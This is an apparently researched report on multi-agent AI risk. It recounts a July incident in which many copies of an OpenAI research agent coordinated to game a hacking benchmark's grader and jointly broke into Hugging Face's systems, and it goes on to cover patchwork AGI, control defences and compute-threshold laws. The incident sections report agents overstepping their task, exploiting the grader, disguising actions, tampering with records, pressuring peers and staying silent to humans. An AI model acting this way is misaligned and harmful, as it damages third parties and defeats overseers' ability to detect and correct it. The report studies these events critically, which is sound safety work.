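Agents also invented new ways to communicate. On 9 July, one created a personal mailbox, which nobody ever used. Five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long, and others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages with a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one recipient trusted a signature without checking it.

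### Risking their own tasks for the group

An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grading works. But an agent on the board that was about to submit could arrange for a message about the grading to reach the others after it had stopped. The agent gained nothing from this, and a mistake could make it fail its own task. Other experiments were riskier because they could destroy the program an agent needed to finish.

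Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and running an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chance of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the group would lose 0.05 passes and gain 0.3. An agent that cares only about its own score will refuse, but one that gives some weight to the others' scores may accept. The case for accepting gets stronger as the group grows, because the same information helps more agents.

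PHASEONE[big] told some long-running agents to act as recruiters, and they looked for agents that had little budget left. Some recruiters applied pressure. When one agent that had agreed to an experiment wanted to wait two more hours, another wrote to it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others, and it apparently went ahead. On 9 July, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it and was never heard from again. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning each other not to repeat the test.

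Some people argue that these agents sacrificed little, which is largely true of the many that believed they had already failed. Those agents had seen the answer through the shortcut and expected the grader to notice, which they called being "poisoned". An agent with a very large remaining budget decided to end its run for the group's benefit, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero. But the argument doesn't cover the agents that were about to submit an answer and still took a small risk for others.

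The agents' willingness to take a loss for one another also had limits. The agent that had first proposed the experiments with the grading prepared one itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task greater than the benefit. Cotra said the agents would take a loss only if it helped the others a lot.

Agents shared what they found even when they had nothing to gain, and several passed on their notes when their budgets were running out. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the risks to others, as people in groups are often tempted to do.

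### How most of the group joined the intrusion

The intrusion on Hugging Face began as a minor side project by some agents that hoped to find information there about how ExploitGym graded its tasks. Early on 11 July, one of them reported that it had found a way in, and another confirmed it. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the intrusion. About 700 agents took part, so about 170 to 220 came from outside that group, mostly newcomers that joined as soon as they found the board. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about the intrusion.

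Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grading, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared access and infrastructure | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
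| Resetting their own test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents had an assignment. The rest joined because others were already there and something useful might turn up, and many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. New coordinators then emerged and gave agents specific parts of the work.

Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope, but concluded "We should continue" because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Refusals were rare. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, and another kept going but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Agents sometimes restrained each other. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another, apparently the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed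 the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person).

None of the agents told a human, although a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. Cotra pointed out that by then the agents had full internet access and could have sent an email.

If the agents had decided independently and each had even a 0.5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that at least one of the 1,200 would do so was 99.8%. Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said he had expected the same of AI agents and had been wrong. He attributed this partly to the similarity of the agents, most of which were the same model with similar instructions. A large group of copies may be no more likely to produce an informer than a single copy.

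The intrusion wound down when a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. They included all eleven agents identified in the analysis as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but suspect an outside cause. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents built shared tools, learned something about how the grading worked and found ways to alter parts of their own transcripts.

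The grading experiments show how the agents built on each other's work. From the first attempts on 9 July, the group learned only that something had read an agent's answer. The effort then faded until PHASEONE[big] made it a priority and assigned it to a series of new owners. All the attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, the recruiters found a promising volunteer, a dozen or more agents suggested improvements, and the experiment revealed part of the command that started the grading. Later agents used that result to design better experiments. A lone agent could not have done this, because it would have had to stop before it could learn anything.

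But the group never found a general way to get past the grader, its main goal, during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. They write that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. For example, agents spent a lot of effort predicting when their computers would restart, and repeatedly announced patterns that turned out to be wrong.

The agents' most damaging mistake was their shared belief in a second check. An agent that had submitted the shortcut answer on the first night would have passed. Agents already on the board helped prevent this by telling newcomers that the grader was strict. In the Ringelmann study, copies that debated also became more likely to agree on a mistake. The OpenAI agents reasonably got their belief from the benchmark's own paper, but the 1,200 of them did not correct it.

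Nobody has compared the group with separate agents that had the same total computing power. Such a test would show how much of what the group achieved came from cooperation and how much from letting a very large number of strong agents work for days. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, so researchers cannot run the test on the same agents.

Cotra said that, according to OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the first group's messages after that group was gone and built on them. By 19 July these later agents had also gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI and completed one of the first group's unfinished projects. Their access to the cluster may have mattered more than the old messages. Patel thought that many of the later agents ran on a more capable model.

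### How reliable the account is

A typical transcript was millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. In one case, an agent missed a large part of the data, and in another, an agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

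The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the group look better coordinated and more impressive than it was, and made its deceptions look more innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but said they might not have noticed.

The numbers are more reliable than the interpretation. To check whether they had most of the transcripts, the researchers chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the action that posted the message in 93 cases and identified the probable author in six more. OpenAI had found only about 30% of the activity in an earlier set of 285 transcripts, and the big projects and the self-sacrifice became clear only with the fuller set. At least 96 transcripts contain actions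 that agents had disguised, but all the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

The figures for motives are weaker because the researchers had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. The evidence on how well the HOLD and VETO rules worked is also weaker, because it is mostly individual stories chosen by the analysing agents.

### How much training had prepared the agents

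OpenAI's training had made a group like this more likely, though nobody planned it. The company writes that an agent in a training run on 12 May could not get a file it needed and left a note for any other agent that might have it. Others found the note the next day and began leaving their own, and by the end of May agents were using the notes to help each other reach the internet. The research model that led the July incident was in training during those weeks.

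OpenAI missed early signs of the coordination. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded saw that agents were using an improvised message board but decided not to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents caused so much traffic that the internal service crashed. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and started again with an empty copy of the service, which also erased the board. Its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. A new board appeared the day after the tests resumed.

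OpenAI also trained its agents to collaborate through an approved tool. Cotra thinks the company's report suggests that training also rewarded using improvised boards. But she says it could not have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents' training included nothing like a five-day campaign with an attack on another company.

This weakens the case that any large population of agents would organise itself, because a model without such training might not respond to a stranger's request for help. But developers want agents that cooperate and don't give up, so such training will probably become more common. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

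### Cotra's assessment

Cotra considers the motives the agents displayed "significantly closer to AI takeover" than anything seen six months earlier, for three reasons. First, the agents pursued their goals for much longer. A year earlier, a typical cheating agent would spend minutes editing the tests meant to check its work, whereas these agents worked for days on projects that might have taken weeks. Second, they collected general resources, such as better internet access, because these might be useful later. Third, they were ready to give up their own chances for the group.

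She thinks the most important mitigating factor was how little the agents thought about people. They hid their actions from automatic checks but rarely from humans, and the agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster were so conspicuous that the company soon shut them down. She doubts this would last. The agents planned around a grading program because a paper had described one, and she expects they would have put the same effort into deceiving people if it had described human reviewers.

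She worries most about a group of agents that secretly starts new agents inside an AI company. The July agents could not do this because OpenAI had given each one a fixed task and budget. She thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up such a group within six months, if they can't already, unless companies dramatically improve their security. The group could then recruit each new model or interfere with its training.

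### Objections to it

Some critics say that Cotra and Patel treat software as if it were human. Cotra answers with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which it is reasonable to speak of a system's goals if this helps to predict what it will do. People say a company wants higher profits without thinking it has feelings. The intentional stance is enough to justify speaking of the agents' goals in July, since they wrote out their plans and then followed them. It doesn't justify expecting them to want what humans in their position would want, and Cotra herself compares them to ants and bees on this point. It is harder to say whether the group as a whole had goals of its own, a question that Google DeepMind's patchwork hypothesis also raises.

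Others suspect that the agents behaved this way because they were taking a hacking test. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more. She mentions an agent that also broke out of its isolation and cheated after OpenAI gave it a biology task without a tool it needed, though one case is weak evidence. Patel replies that agents that misbehave only when hacking would still be dangerous, because companies will use many agents for security work.

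The agents also had a very modest goal. They wanted a passing score on a test and showed no interest in keeping power, so the incident was far from a takeover. Cotra would answer that almost any goal gives agents a reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. The incident supports the claim about resources, because the agents gathered some that they had no immediate use for. It gives much less support to the claim about interference, since few of them tried to avoid interference from people.

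The incident probably falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, though it was not easy. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters, according to Patel, who cited the company's own report. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and did not connect its agents with the attack until the next day.

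Cotra does not regard populations of weak agents as the main danger. She expects many of the frightening things frontier systems do now to be common among open models in a couple of years, but by then frontier systems will be capable of much worse. Agents inside an AI company are also close to enormous computing power and the next generation of models, which an outside group would lack. Her argument about which systems are the most dangerous at a given time is convincing. But OpenAI could shut down the model that led the attack, and nobody could do that with an open-weight model.

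## DeepMind's patchwork AGI hypothesis

One company launched all the agents in the July incident, and nearly all of them were copies of one strong model. Seven months earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had described a danger in which nobody builds or launches the whole system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one institution will develop AGI as a single system and can test and correct it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability may appear first in a network of agents that each lack it, which they call a patchwork AGI. Agents would delegate tasks to others that do them better, and AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. This is a hypothesis about future networks, and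 they report no experiment.

### Why a network might get there first

Models have uneven abilities. The same model may reason at a doctoral level on a hard problem and then fail at a trivial one, so one agent may be strong where another is weak. The software around a model, such as its tools and fixed procedures, adds to the differences between agents. For example, a procedure for checking invoices makes an agent better at that task and may make it worse at others.

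Specialised agents are also cheap. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often use a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce a great many of them, along with systems that choose among them.

These specialists are only useful to each other if they can connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardizes how models use outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as better agents. If connecting an agent remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later, but if it costs almost nothing, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

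They add that digital agents can coordinate better than people. Agents exchange information quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. Copies of one model would also have fewer conflicting aims. But copies also share the same gaps, which weakens the argument from complementary skills. In the Ringelmann study, 30 copies often counted as only one or two independent agents. A patchwork needs members different enough to fill each other's gaps but similar enough to cooperate, and nobody knows how easily one network can meet both requirements.

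The argument from unevenness also gets weaker as single models improve. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which means it completed about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Each such advance makes it somewhat less likely that AGI will first appear in a network of agents rather than in a single model. The economic argument still holds, since a company might prefer cheap specialists even after a general model exists.

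### The financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can do an analysis that none of its members could do alone.

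But the agents in this example may fall short only because each has a different tool. A single agent that could search, read filings and run code might do the whole job. Google's controlled comparison is better evidence because it gave single agents and teams the same tools, and centralised teams still did far better on finance questions. However, teams did much worse on tasks whose steps depend on each other, which a general system would also have to do.

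A person presumably set up agent A to coordinate the others. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that becomes general without anyone intending it, since people who assemble a general system on purpose can add safeguards as they go. The network's skills might accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator might suddenly get much more out of existing agents. The network might not even need an orchestrator if agents could find each other in directories and buy the skills they lacked. Moltbook's agents could reach each other and still hardly cooperated, but they had no market for skills.

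People could also be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the system a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives but hired humans for narrow expert jobs or physical work.

### How anyone would notice

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but it can't do the same for a patchwork, which no one releases as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents work together and look for a stable, busy cluster forming inside the network, an "intelligence core". If general ability arrives gradually, no single threshold will mark its arrival, and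 the rate at which ability grows will be more informative.

These signs would be hard to interpret. Even repeated failures cannot prove that no member could do a task alone. A busy cluster might just be a payment service that all the agents use. Agents can also be copied, deleted or replaced by helpers of their own, so it may be unclear which agents are members.

Someone also has to be able to see the network. Although OpenAI had the July agents' messages on its own systems, it took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. A patchwork spread over hundreds of companies would be much harder to see, because each company would hold only its own part of the record.

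### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a similar picture several years earlier, and it worried him less. His report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), called it Comprehensive AI Services. Many AI systems would each perform a limited task, such as translating text or designing a chip, with limited resources and time. One of the services would be developing new services. The system as a whole would be general because it could produce any service it lacked, even if no single service was general. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that such a technology base is not itself an agent, though it can supply agents as products.

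People often argue that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replied that this applies to goals with no limit in scope or time. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but seeking power would only make it worse at translating.

He also argued that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Suppose three agents vote on a budget. The first prefers chips to staff and staff to data, the second prefers staff to data and data to chips, and the third prefers data to chips and chips to staff. Two of the three prefer chips to staff, two prefer staff to data, and two prefer data to chips, so the group has no consistent preference to pursue even though each agent's preferences are consistent.

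Drexler did not think this made AI services safe. Criminals could use the services, and organisations that used them might seek power. He thought evolutionary pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems nobody had designed as agents, and he left the conditions for avoiding this to further study. Tomašev and colleagues are in effect studying those conditions.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several discussions of the model with Drexler, calls his ideas important but questions many of his conclusions. Drexler's claim that highly autonomous general agents would offer no compelling value now looks doubtful. Today's agents are products, as he predicted, but companies have trained them to persist and let them run for days, and some no longer resemble a service with a limited task.

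### A hopeful reading

Some writers expect advanced AI to take a collective form and welcome the prospect. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with eventually trillions of agents.

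Their main evidence about AI comes from within single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates, with questions and corrections from different points of view, and prompting for more of this conversation made the models more accurate. This is good evidence that varied perspectives help reasoning, but it does not show that separate agents will reason well together. If one model can produce this debate alone, multiple agents may even be unnecessary.

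Evans and colleagues do see a control problem. They doubt that the usual way of training a model to behave well, with human feedback, can scale to billions of agents, because it resembles a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment", which means giving agents defined roles in institutions that check each other. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury each have a role, whoever fills it. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, with people holding some of the roles throughout.

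Tomašev and colleagues share the premise that ability can belong to a group, but they worry that nobody will notice when it becomes dangerous or be responsible for what it does. They also propose an institutional remedy, so the disagreement is mainly about whether good institutions will arrive in time. The Sumerians had centuries to adjust their institutions, while a network of agents might become far more capable in months. The example of the scribe who could not understand his own system is also less comforting if nobody else can understand the system either.

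Institutions that agents create can also serve harmful purposes. The July agents developed ownership rules, vetoes and signed messages within days, and used them to coordinate a break-in.

### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme answered the essay in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He objects to the inference that because humans become more intelligent together by socialising, agents will too. He argues that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity, and cites the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity may now roughly cancel out. In that case, past gains in collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that goes into AI models, but neither people nor agents would get much further.

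Holme does not claim to know this is true, and he offers no measurements. He wants researchers to find out before going further, and to stop arguing from analogies with human society, including the ones he uses. Developers may optimise agents for profit or academic success until they no longer resemble people. He also warns against trusting promises of a breakthrough from people with vested interests. Three members of a Google research team wrote the *Science* essay, though that is no reason to dismiss its argument.

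His point about stupidity has some support, since both the debating copies in the Ringelmann study and the July agents talked each other into shared mistakes.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. They say specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, so the gains often come from parallel work. They call it an open research question how far a collective of identical language models can outperform the sum of its members, even if the members start with different instructions.

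This admission is significant because one of the report's four routes to superintelligence is the coordination of many agents, and that route starts with agents already as capable as a typical person. Weak agents would start below that level. The patchwork hypothesis is more plausible if its members are truly different models, but even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

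### When a group counts as one agent

Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has its own beliefs and aims, which may differ from those of its members. A firm is the standard example, since it can keep to a plan while its staff come and go. A market has no plan, though it also achieves things that no participant could, because prices combine what many traders know. AI agents might form automated firms that trade with each other in a market.

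A court can fine or dissolve a firm, but a market has no single defendant. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law can hold a firm liable as a single entity, and they suggest similar structures for groups of agents.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for whether a group of agents is itself a single agent. The group counts as one if treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it will do, including after somebody changes its circumstances or members. Cotra used the same kind of reasoning, from Daniel Dennett, to justify speaking of the July agents' goals.

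A system can have a goal that none of its parts has. Their simplest example is a learning system called an actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is a high rating from the critic, so neither part seeks reward. Suppose action X brings a reward of 3 and action Y a reward of 5. Once the critic has learned this, the actor chooses Y. If an engineer raises X's reward to 8, the critic will learn the new value and the actor will switch to X. You could have predicted the switch by treating the whole system as one agent that seeks reward.

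Any behaviour is consistent with an agent that doesn't care what happens, so Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent only if its behaviour responds to at least some changes. They also prove that a group fails this test if its members' ways of acting stay fixed whatever else changes, provided the description of the group keeps all the information its members act on. For example, a set of scripts that would carry on regardless of their effects would fail.

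They also tested the idea in a simulation where 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but were harmed by the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution levels would stay the same.

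| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error if nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country picks the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was expected because, under that rule, a country behaves exactly like one large citizen. The median result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the rule for combining their votes determined how much a country resembled an agent. Similarly, we can't examine AI agents separately to find out whether their population is one agent.

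Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to groups of language-model agents, but have not done so. To apply it to the July group, researchers would have had to change something, perhaps by telling the agents that no second check existed, and then see whether a single-agent model predicted the agents' response.

### Losing control with and without a shared goal

Control would most obviously become impossible or extremely hard to regain if the system resisted. It would have to move to new machines, hide or win people over, and keep doing so while its opponents adapted. Agents with unrelated aims would have little reason to do this for each other, and people could shut them down one at a time. The July agents took risks for the group because nearly all of them wanted the same information about the grading.

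A shared goal also makes it harder to use AI systems to watch each other. In one proposed safety method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which works only if they don't collude. Drexler argued that such collusion is easy to disrupt, but the silence of the July agents suggests that it can be quite robust among near-identical agents.

People could also lose control of a network that has no goals of its own. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on a market of agents, switching it off might do more damage than leaving it on, even if no agent resisted. This could happen with Drexler's limited services too.

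Agents without a common aim can also produce results that nobody chose. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work in which competing agents, each acting rationally, quickly used up a shared resource. Tomašev and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. These are much smaller failures than a takeover, but they would be hard to correct if no single agent were at fault and no owner could fix the problem alone.

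The two dangers need different precautions. Cutting off communication between agents would weaken a group pursuing a common goal, but it would do nothing about dependence, which people can reduce only by keeping other ways of doing the work.

### The four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to work in controlled markets, protected by four layers of defence.

| Layer | Main measures | What it requires |
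|---|---|---|
| Market design | Separation from the open internet, registered identities, deposits, automatic halts | Agents do business inside the market |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, containment, a reliable off switch | Somebody certifies agents before entry |
| Monitoring | Risk indicators, searches for an intelligence core, independent human overseers | Overseers can see the interactions |
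| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international rules | Authorities can find a responsible owner |

In the market, every agent would have an identity that could not be forged, tied to a legal owner. The owner would answer for that agent and any agents it created. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI judged that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee, because that makes the database worse for everyone else. A sudden rise in transactions, or one group hoarding resources, would trigger responses ranging from higher charges to a complete stop. Overseers would keep some of the thresholds secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

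Tomašev and colleagues are most open about a weakness they call the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so is also a way out. They want people to check important actions, but agents could overwhelm the checkers. If a million agents each proposed one important action a day and each check took a minute, about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts could keep up. If each agent proposed one a minute, it would take about three million people.

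Agents that already work on the open internet are outside this market. Moltbook could not count its members accurately. Deposits and fees work only on agents that want to trade in the market, and a group that steals passwords or computing power does not need access to it. Certification helps only if customers insist on it. Safety checks take computing power and time, so an agent that skips them can be faster and cheaper, though Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will be able to charge more.

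The off switch has a similar limit. It has to reach every task that an agent has passed on to other agents, which is difficult even in one company's systems. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines can remove the switch.

The layers also have to fail for different reasons. If four layers each missed one attack in ten independently, one attack in 10,000 would get past all of them. If a shared cause made all four miss the same attacks, one in ten would get through. In July, OpenAI's filters, isolation and monitoring all failed to stop the agents, and the same company had made the decisions about all three.

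These defences look most useful against a patchwork that emerges by accident from ordinary commerce, because its agents would belong to registered businesses that could lose customers. They would do much less against a population that someone deliberately ran outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its members' interactions happen in the open, where overseers can regulate them. That is plausible for a market that keeps good records, but the July agents tampered with their records.

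Many of the proposed measures still need to be developed, and putting them into practice would require a central body to register agents, judge disputes and order halts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture that body and could then switch off the defences or use them as weapons.

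## Laws and company thresholds written for single frontier models

Nobody has set up the central body that Tomašev and colleagues' defences would need. The laws that currently apply to populations of agents were written for single models. Most of them set a training-compute threshold and impose duties on whoever trains a model above it. If the fifth step of the argument is right, the individually weak models in a dangerous population would all fall below these thresholds.

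### What triggers a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The provider, usually the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model as a systemic risk.

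The European Commission may place a model below the threshold under the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. Scalability and access to tools would make a weak model useful in a large population, so the Act could reach some fleets of weak agents. The user criterion is less helpful because Annex XIII presumes a high impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, and a customer with 100,000 agents is still one business user.

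A model that has crossed the compute threshold may still escape these duties if it is behind the frontier. The underlying legal test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A provider that has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model can therefore argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the argument succeeds, the model is exempt, though the Commission could still designate it later.

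Three American states draw their line ten times higher:

| Law | Training compute | Who has the heaviest duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers above a revenue line | In force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Enacted 2026, audits from 2028 |

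California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such incidents include a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

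New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act uses the same 10^26 definition of a frontier model as California's law (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed California's model (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Its large developers must also address risks from internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

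All three state laws impose their duties on the developer. A company or criminal gang that downloads an open-weight model and runs 100,000 copies has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under these laws.

California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. But the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier". That review is unlikely to extend the definition to weaker models.

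California's reporting rules have a similar gap. The law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models that are not frontier models. But it defines such incidents in terms of frontier models, so on a strict reading no incident with a weaker model would qualify.

Even the July incident is a doubtful case under that definition. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The incident might still qualify under a clause covering a frontier model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. That clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it, and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tampered with records during a hacking test not designed to elicit deception, so a lawyer could argue either side.

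### A fleet below the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's figure. Someone then runs 100,000 copies for a year. Each produces 50 tokens a second, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token:

100,000 × 50 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The fleet uses about six times as much compute as the training did, and three times the EU's threshold. Based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's inference chips, it would need about 4,000 H100-equivalents.

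If the copies do ordinary work for customers, none of the four laws counts the compute they use. The EU counts compute that adds to a model's capabilities before deployment, while the state definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rule with a revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none attached a duty to inference. This is true of the thresholds, but the EU can also designate a model that falls below its threshold.

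The answer changes if the company uses the fleet to improve its model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains on synthetic data (text generated by a model) has to count the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the company trains the same model further on its fleet's unpublished output, the total reaches about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cross the EU's threshold after about 58 days' worth of output, even ignoring the compute for the extra training. California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, and even if a court counted the compute used to generate it, the total would be little more than a third of the state's 10^26 threshold.

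The guidelines also exclude compute used purely for diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This exception would probably cover the compute that OpenAI's agents used on ExploitGym in July. Providers also do not have to count the compute that trained a larger "parent" model when they distill it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. A weak model can therefore gain some of the benefit of a very large training run that is not counted in its own total.

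### Company thresholds

The leading companies set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. That year's versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set comparable levels. A model that reached one of these levels needed stronger safeguards against misuse or theft.

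OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not set thresholds for groups of agents, but a group's work could still meet some of the thresholds they did set. OpenAI would treat its AI as Critical if, for several months, the AI produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that could replace any of its teams of AI researchers at about the same cost. Neither test depends on whether one agent or 10,000 did the work. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, however, was the ability to do the whole job of a single entry-level remote researcher.

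Company thresholds apply to each company's own models, so they can't detect a population that mixes several companies' products. Research published in 2024 found that people could combine two seemingly safe models to do things that neither would do alone. A model could therefore pass all of its developer's tests and still be used in such a combination.

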